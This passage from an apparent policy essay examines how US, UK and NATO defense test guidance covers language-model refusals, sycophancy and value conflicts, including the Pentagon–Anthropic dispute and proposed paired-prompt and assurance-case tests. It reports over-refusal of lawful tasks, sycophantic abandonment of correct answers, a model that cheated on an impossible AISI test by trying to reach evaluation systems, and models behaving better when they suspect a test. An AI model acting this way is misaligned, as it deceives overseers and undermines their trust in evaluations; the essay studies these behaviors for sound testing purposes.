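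Both measurements may miss value conflicts that lead a model to leave things out rather than refuse. Because FitzGerald and colleagues searched for refusal phrases first, a reply that left out the useful part without any such phrase would count as an answer. A tester could look for these omissions with matched tasks, such as asking for a plan to move 12 tons of fertilizer by road, then for the same plan with 12 tons of artillery shells, and scoring both against ten things that any road move needs. If the fertilizer plans average nine of the ten and the shell plans average six, the model is doing worse work on the military task without refusing it.

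### What the guidance asks about refusals

None of the guidance appears to include a measure of how often a model refuses lawful military tasks. The closest is item 5.1.6 of CDAO's Generative AI Toolkit, an optional check of whether a system performs well when the task requires toxic content. For instance, an intelligence analyst who needs an exact translation of an enemy's threats can't use a model that softens them. But the item is about offensive language, and a model could translate every threat faithfully and still refuse to discuss munitions.

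Paragraph 36 of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 contains a testing duty that would fit language models well, but it applies to robotic and autonomous systems. A British team buying a civilian system of that kind must identify the "military delta", the difference between civilian and military conditions of use, and test the AI to understand any drop in performance. A commercial assistant that answers a haulage company's questions but refuses an artillery regiment's has this kind of drop. The paragraphs on digital systems, which include language models, contain no equivalent duty. A careful team could still apply the duty to a language model, since paragraph 29 accepts that some concepts apply to both classes of system.

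Other British provisions are broader. For AI developed outside the UK, the organization's Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets UK policy (paragraph 113), and the ministry expects suppliers to know the defense context (paragraph 199). The ministry also distinguishes harmful effects from a capability's intended military effects (paragraph 55). A model trained to treat all violence as harmful doesn't make that distinction, so a British team could cite paragraph 55 when asking a vendor to change the model. Any of these provisions could justify a refusal test, but none mentions one.

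### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, Defense One reported. The strategy covers trained values in a separate rule against ideological tuning, which echoes the 2025 neutrality order.

A model that refuses lawful work could satisfy both rules. A vendor can sign a contract that permits any lawful use and then deliver a model that refuses most questions about targeting, because the clause gives the customer permission without changing what the model does. The rule on tuning is about truthfulness, and a refusal isn't a false statement. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", but applying that standard to a trained refusal would require measuring how often a model refuses and deciding how often is too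 often.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-known conflict over limits on military AI was mainly about a contract. Anthropic had supplied Claude to defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 CDAO awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

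| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using its products; Hegseth announces that he will designate it a supply chain risk |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation during the case |
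| August 27 | The district court in California rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks that court's full bench to rehear the case |

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still do serious harm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that its limits on these uses came from knowing how the models behave, not from a wish to second-guess military operations. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

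The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that, to get an exception to one of the limits, the department would have to call them in real time. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. Michael also wrote that Anthropic could alter or disable the model during a war and that the model might contain hidden biases. An Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation added to the distrust, although Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

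Michael extended the argument to trained values in a television interview. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he objected to a policy preference "baked into the model" through Anthropic's constitution, the company's written principles for Claude. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he said such preferences could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armor, but that the designation was "not meant to be punitive". A tester could check whether Claude tends to give worse help with armor design by comparing it with other models. Neither side appears to have published such a comparison.

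The two courts applied different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a procurement statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied the company due process and exceeded its authority under the statute. It also noted that the Pentagon remains free to choose its vendors.

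The appeals court in Washington applied a broader 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that shaping Claude's behavior through training can count as manipulating a product, whatever the motive. A deployed model may stay unchanged, but the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets subversion and deception and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

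The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, but the California court has set aside the other one. The rehearing request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

### What the dispute changed for testing

The dispute affected which vendors the Pentagon uses and what their contracts allow, but it has had no visible effect on test guidance. Neither the operational test manual nor CDAO's toolkit appears to have been updated to include a measure of model refusals.

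The lawsuit revealed some testing that the public had known little about. Before a new Claude model enters operational use, the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate it independently of Anthropic. They give it prompts that imitate real uses and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. This could include dispositional testing, depending on the prompts. The California court observed that the government's record contained no discussion of why such tests would fail to find drift or hidden biases.

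One reasonable answer to the court's point, at least for rare behaviors, is that ruling out, with 95% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts takes about 300,000 prompts without a failure. Tests of today's model also can't show what values a vendor will train into the next one. But these problems apply to every vendor. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Katsas raised the model's unpredictability, which is common to AI models, while the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust and warned of "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Testing can partly address unpredictability, but it helps much less with distrust of a company's future decisions.

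### Supplier limits in Britain

*AI in defence*, by British lawyers at Hogan Lovells, discusses the same problem using an invented case. A defense organization urgently buys a tool called Raven Assist to sort sensor data. The supplier's terms forbid using it to select or guide lethal force. A contractor later connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a person made the decision, but the supplier argues that the tool has still come too close to lethal force.

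The law firm advises suppliers to back the limits they care about most with technical controls, such as access permissions and hard constraints. These limits would be easier to test than a contract clause, because testers could see what the software blocks before anyone relies on it. But they could also stop lawful work mid-mission, whereas a breach of contract usually leads to an argument afterward. Raven Assist's supplier can also suspend the service under its contract, so the customer needs a fallback even if the model never refuses.

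Hogan Lovells reports that the ministry's AI Model Arena went live in March 2026 and suggests using it early to test likely deployment boundaries. One suitable test would count how often a model refuses lawful defense tasks.

### Testing for too many refusals and too few

A model that refuses a lawful task can lead to deaths, for example if a medic or an air defense crew has to start again with another tool. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that closed military models should aim for zero refusals. But a model with no limits left would help with an unlawful order as readily as with a lawful one. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a plan that once needed twenty staff officers gave twenty people the chance to object. If software does most of their work, fewer people can object. Amodei made a related argument in a January 2026 essay calling for firm limits on AI abuses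 within democracies.

A benchmark of legitimate queries can't detect the second danger, because a model that answers everything gets the best possible score. FitzGerald and colleagues filtered requests for illegal activity out of their machine-written set. Filtering makes sense for measuring unnecessary refusals, but a buyer who used only the benchmark score would favor the model with the fewest limits.

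Paired prompts could measure both. For example, a tester could write 200 pairs of requests for strike plans, with the two requests in each pair differing in one fact, such as whether a building is an ammunition depot or a working hospital. The results below are invented.

| | Cautious model | Compliant model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful requests refused | 90 (45%) | 2 (1%) | 8 (4%) |
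| Unlawful requests refused | 196 (98%) | 6 (3%) | 186 (93%) |

The compliant model scores better if the tester counts only lawful requests, but the choice is harder when unlawful requests count too. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are unlawful, the selective model stops 90 more of them than the compliant one. It also refuses about 3,000 more lawful requests, or about 33 for each extra unlawful one it stops. A commander might accept that ratio for strike planning, where an unlawful plan could kill patients, but not for logistics.

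Refusals are also a weak safeguard. The model has only the user's description of the target, so an officer who calls the hospital a depot may get the plan. A hospital's legal protection can change if an enemy uses it for attacks, and the model can't check whether that has happened. The Pentagon can fairly argue that commanders and military lawyers are better placed to judge. Still, a refusal might make an honest but hurried officer look at the target again.

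Lawyers would have to check the pairs, and allies could not always share them because their laws differ. Britain has banned cluster munitions, so a request to plan a strike with them would count as unlawful there, but it could be lawful for an American unit.

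## Whether the existing duties already require tests of tendencies

None of the guidance mentions a test like the paired strike requests, the repeated objections or the invented regulations. A program office therefore has to run such tests only if one of its general duties requires them. Some officials and testers think evidence of performance is enough. One could also argue that the general duties already cover tendencies. Some safety researchers want tests of tendencies themselves.

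### The case for relying on performance

The UK Ministry of Defence comes closest to making this view official, because paragraph 60 of JSP 936 treats effectiveness and performance as what matters when nobody can explain a decision. O'Brien argues for a similar view from a tester's position. Whether language models reason is a question for universities and AI laboratories, while a defense tester needs to know how well a system helps its users with tasks that call for reasoning. A system can give satisfactory support even if it doesn't reason as people do. The same argument might apply to sycophancy, since a brigade staff needs a sound plan more than it needs to know whether its software is sycophantic.

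A formula makes the argument more precise:

expected harm = sum over all situations of P(situation) × average harm in that situation

A test that draws situations with the same probabilities as real service gives an unbiased estimate of this sum, even if the tester doesn't know about tendencies such as sycophancy. Each tendency adds to the total exactly the harm it causes, so a unit can tolerate one that adds almost nothing. The approach also doesn't need a list of bad behaviors, which is an advantage because any such list will be incomplete.

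A trial contains few of the situations that matter most. In a trial of 400 planning questions where officers wrongly dispute a right answer four times, an assistant that abandons 40% of its right answers when challenged has a 13% chance of keeping all four (0.6⁴). If it gives way once or twice, the tester sees one or two errors on top of the 40 or so that a 90% accurate assistant makes anyway. The error count is a fair measure of average harm if every error does similar harm. But if one dispute in a hundred concerns a bridge that a tank column is about to cross, the estimate of average harm depends largely on whether the trial happened to include such a dispute.

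A careful tester would add more high-stakes disputes and then weight the results to match how often such disputes actually occur. This is good statistical practice, but it also means choosing a condition and counting how often the assistant gives way under it, which is dispositional testing even if the tester doesn't call it that.

The probabilities also change after deployment. Officers who discover that arguing can change the assistant's answers may argue more often, which would make the trial's estimate out of date. A tester who has measured the 40% rate, rather than only an overall score, can recalculate the harm for any number of disputes, as long as the new disputes resemble the old ones.

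### The case that the duties already reach tendencies

O'Brien's work also supports this view, since it treats the Pentagon's demand for scientific rigor as a reason to design tests with false premises and repeated challenges. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work for CDAO, similarly expect programs to reuse evidence from existing test, safety and security processes where they can. Neither paper argues outright that current duties require a sycophancy test, but an advocate could find plenty of support for that argument in the texts.

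The British text offers the better argument that existing duties already require tests of tendencies. An officer who disputes a correct load limit is either inside or outside the operational design domain. If such officers are inside, paragraph 170 requires the team to demonstrate the AI across that domain, including realistic edge cases. If they are outside, paragraph 171 requires the team to demonstrate safe behavior there, and paragraph 78 requires a defined response to any input the team could reasonably expect. Mistaken officers are common enough to expect, so one of these duties always applies.

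The argument is sound, but no team can demonstrate everything in a domain, so someone has to choose a sample. A team might describe the domain of a planning tool by four kinds of terrain, three phases of an operation and five kinds of unit. If it tests all 60 combinations, it can report 100% coverage. If it also records whether the user has expressed no view, a correct view or a mistaken one, there are 180 combinations, and the same tests cover only a third. Paragraph 173 recommends coverage metrics as evidence but leaves the team to decide what to count.

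Paragraph 4.3.b.(3) of the Department of Defense manual sets a comparable duty. Test organizations must define the operational space, collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance "across the full space". Since the test organization, not the vendor, defines that space, an evaluator could include cases where an officer is mistaken, but could also overlook them and still write a plausible rationale.

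Whether the manual's requirement on emergent behavior covers tests of tendencies is more debatable. The requirement also covers "negative test results", and the glossary defines negative testing as deliberately giving software invalid or unexpected inputs. A false load limit typed by an officer is arguably such an input. But the requirement concerns systems that learn from their input data, and an assistant that changes its answer from 40 tons to 60 after an objection has probably not learned anything in the sense the department meant.

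The manual's count of "unintended tasks" is less useful, because an assistant that endorses the wrong limit is still doing its assigned task, though badly. The count would suit an AI agent that ordered the transport without being asked.

### The two assistants as a staff-planning tool

A brigade that wanted software to draft courses of action and movement schedules could easily have to choose between the two assistants from the opening comparison. Both answer 90% of factual questions correctly. When a user disputes a right answer, the first assistant abandons it 2% of the time and the second 40%.

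The American manual would not require an AI-specific operational test for either assistant, because paragraph 1.1.b excludes generative AI. General duties to test software would still apply. If the Pentagon lifted the exclusion, paragraph 4.1.a.(5) would require accuracy metrics, on which the two assistants score the same. Paragraph 3.2.b.(3)(d) would also require testers to verify the model's behavior with operational test cases. The second assistant would fail only if some of those cases included a planner who was confident and wrong.

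CDAO's toolkit does not require testing either assistant. A team that chose to use the calibration gate, item 5.1.13, could pass both if it asked only plain questions. The team would catch the second assistant if it repeated the questions with objections, or if it had already recorded a concern about giving in to users.

JSP 936 applies because paragraph 11 lists course-of-action development and logistics planning among the uses in scope. A team following paragraphs 170 and 171 would catch the second assistant if it counted disputes as part of normal use. Paragraph 82 gives the team another reason to check, since it requires teams to analyze the effects of reasonable failure modes and consider whether failures could cascade between systems. If the planning tool sends its schedule to software that orders fuel, one false load limit could misdirect both the tanks and the fuel.

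A British team could also reduce the danger without measuring the tendency. Paragraph 75 requires measures that constrain or bound a system's behavior. The team could make the tool take every load limit from an engineers' database and prevent it from changing those limits in conversation. For such facts, this restriction is probably cheaper and more reliable than a test. It would help little with judgments, such as how long an enemy battalion will take to react, where a planner may push the assistant toward an optimistic answer.

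NATO's reliability principle calls for testing within defined use cases, through NATO or national procedures. A member that bought the tool would probably rely on its own procedures, so testing would catch the second assistant only if those procedures were good enough. According to Breaking Defense, CDAO's responsible AI director told a conference that the office had developed a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit with NATO and mapped it to NATO's principles. This version gives testers more questions to ask, but it does not add a requirement to ask them.

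The table extends the comparison to all four behaviors. "Required" means a team could not reasonably meet a mandatory provision without looking for the behavior. "Permitted" means the text gives testers grounds to look for it, but they could comply without looking. "Silent" means nothing in the text points to such a test.

| Behavior | American manual, if it covered generative AI | CDAO's toolkit | JSP 936 | NATO's principles |
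|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Required | Permitted | Permitted | Silent |
| Sycophancy | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Silent |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Required | Permitted | Required | Permitted |
| Value conflict | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Silent |

While the exclusion lasts, every entry in the manual's column is effectively "silent" for a language model. Hallucination is marked "required" in that column because paragraph 4.1.b.(1) says test plans must account for it. In Britain, performance targets require a team to count wrong answers, but not to find out how many were guesses. Value conflicts are marked "permitted" for both texts because a refusal is a failure to do an assigned task, so a tester may include tasks the model is likely to refuse.

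Some of these ratings are arguable. Anyone who thinks a mistaken officer is plainly a realistic edge case would change the British entry for sycophancy to "required". Paragraph 69 explicitly requires analyzing models for unwanted bias, so the entry for bias needs no such inference.

### The case for separate tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian body that tests advanced models, says in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that safety increasingly depends on the ability to "audit models for concerning propensities before deployment", monitor them in use, and investigate incidents. The closest defense equivalent is the Federation of American Scientists' proposal to build behavioral benchmarks into Pentagon testing.

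The main argument is that a tendency may appear only under conditions that nobody thought to sample. AISI found an example by accident when a setup error made one of its tests of cyber skills impossible to pass. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. If the task had been solvable, the test would presumably have shown much less of the model's persistence.

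Someone who favors performance evidence could fairly answer that the alarm worked. But sycophancy sets off no alarm, because officers have no reason to report software that gives in when they argue with it.

A harder objection is that a dispositional test also samples only the conditions somebody thought to vary, so it may miss what nobody imagined. But it can save each program office from having to think of the conditions to test by itself. For example, impossible tasks are now known to provoke cheating, so any tester can include some. Kapusta and colleagues suggest a database of common AI hazards to make risk assessments faster and more consistent, and it could also list conditions that bring out particular tendencies.

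Separate tests also make sense only if the tendency is stable enough to predict behavior on other kinds of task. A tester can check this by measuring how often an assistant gives way on nine kinds of planning question and using those rates to predict the rate on a tenth. If the nine rates all fall between 35% and 45%, a rate near 40% on the tenth would be good evidence of a general tendency. If they range from 0% to 90%, their average predicts very little, and the unit would do better to test its own tasks one by one.

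Testers can already measure at least one tendency, since AISI has counted models' attempts to cheat on its tests. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples that people had identified by hand. It still treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. Detection is less of a problem in a pushback test on load limits, because a simple comparison shows whether the figure changed.

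### Models that suspect a test

A good score is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested, and the resulting error can be large. For example, an assistant might abandon 2% of its right answers when it suspects a test and 40% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of trials, the measured rate is 3.9% (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40). If it suspects a test only 10% of the time during real staff work, the rate in service is about 36%.

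A tester can partly correct the estimate by sorting the trials according to whether the assistant was suspicious. Out of 1,000 trials, the assistant would be unsuspecting in 50 and would give way in 20 of those. That puts the rate for unsuspecting trials somewhere between 25% and 55%, a wide range but well above 3.9%. The method works only if the model's written reasoning reveals its suspicions. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so this evidence may become less reliable.

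A model's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less for sycophancy than for cheating or sabotage. A model is more likely to recognize a test when the scenario tempts it to do something dramatic than when it involves a dispute over a load limit, which resembles staff work. Suspicion also doesn't guarantee good behavior. The model in the impossible cyber test targeted the evaluation systems themselves, so it presumably had some idea that it was being evaluated, and it tried to cheat anyway.

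Defenders of operational testing can reasonably reply that a model which suspects it is being tested will find real users harder to recognize as a test than a script. O'Brien describes users who forget things, leave out context, use jargon and make typing errors, and recommends building such variation into tests. O'Brien also describes unscripted "free play", in which testers let people work naturally and label the conditions afterward. These conversations should resemble actual use much more closely than a large set of tidy prompts does.

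But a model could recognize a military trial in other ways. Exercises often use invented countries, and staffs commonly label exercise messages so that nobody acts on them by mistake. The American manual's rules could also make tests recognizable. Independent test data must use pre-existing scenarios, such as those for defense planning, and testers must use automation "to the maximum extent possible". Programs may also rely on simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions. The disputes with the highest stakes would therefore tend to occur in simulation, where the model could most easily tell that nothing was real.

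To check how recognizable a trial is, testers could show the model 500 extracts from the trial and 500 from real staff work, with any markings removed, and ask it which is which. A model that couldn't tell would be right about half the time, give or take three percentage points. A score of 80% would mean the model could often recognize the trial even though real users took part. A score near 50% would be encouraging, though a model might notice more than it reports.

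Records from service offer a better comparison because the work is real. A team could sample conversations in which an officer disputed a correct answer and compare the assistant's behavior with its test results. If the assistant abandoned the correct answer in 3% of test disputes but 20% of real ones, the test score did not reflect its behavior in service. Paragraph 175 already requires British teams that demonstrate performance somewhere other than the final operational system to analyze, understand and mitigate the differences. A model's ability to distinguish the test setting from the operational one is such a difference, although the ministry was probably thinking of hardware and data feeds.

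### What an assurance case could carry

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Kapusta and colleagues build their framework around the top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims, plan how to support each one, gather the evidence and obtain acceptance from the people responsible. After fielding, they reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when they identify unanticipated risks.

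A claim about a tendency fits this structure well. For the planning tool, a team might write four:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant abandons no more than 5% of right answers when a user disputes them | 600 disputes that vary the user's rank, tone and subject |
| It still accepts justified corrections | 200 disputes in which the user is right |
| It behaves in service as it did in tests | Trials sorted by suspicion; a sample of service records |
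| The rates hold after each update | The same disputes, run on every new version |

The second assistant would abandon about 240 right answers out of 600, so it would fail the first claim. The first assistant would abandon about 12, which puts its true rate below 3.5% with reasonable confidence. If an assistant abandoned 24, its measured rate would be 4%, but its true rate could be almost 6%, so the team would need more trials before it could support the claim.

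The format is useful mainly because it exposes missing evidence. When a program reports 90% accuracy, readers may assume that the figure covers disputes. If the claim about disputes has its own line, they can easily see when no evidence is listed beside it. The third claim is especially useful because few test reports include a reason to expect that a result will carry over to use.

The strength of the case depends on its list of claims, which Kapusta and colleagues leave to the developer. They prescribe no acceptable level of performance or risk and no particular test method, and they concede that testers may be unable to cover all foreseeable uses. A developer could try to exclude disputes between users and the tool from the case by defining the tool's scope as neutral questions from trained users. The framework makes that harder because the description of scope has to include foreseeable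 misuse, and planners can easily be expected to argue with the tool.

The framework's reliance on stakeholder acceptance is another weak point. It counts a system as assured when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and accept the case for it. Those stakeholders may include officers who have used the assistant for months and like it partly because it agrees with them. Reviewers should therefore settle the 5% limit before anyone tries the assistant.

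The framework is a proposal, so an American program can ignore it. Britain has made part of the idea binding. Under paragraph 191, teams must analyze any unique safety risks that arise from an AI system's behavior and include them in the relevant safety cases. The team behind a planning tool would have to cover the risk that the tool sends a 60-ton tank over a bridge rated for 40 tons, but the team could probably leave out a tendency to praise a colonel's weak but harmless plan.
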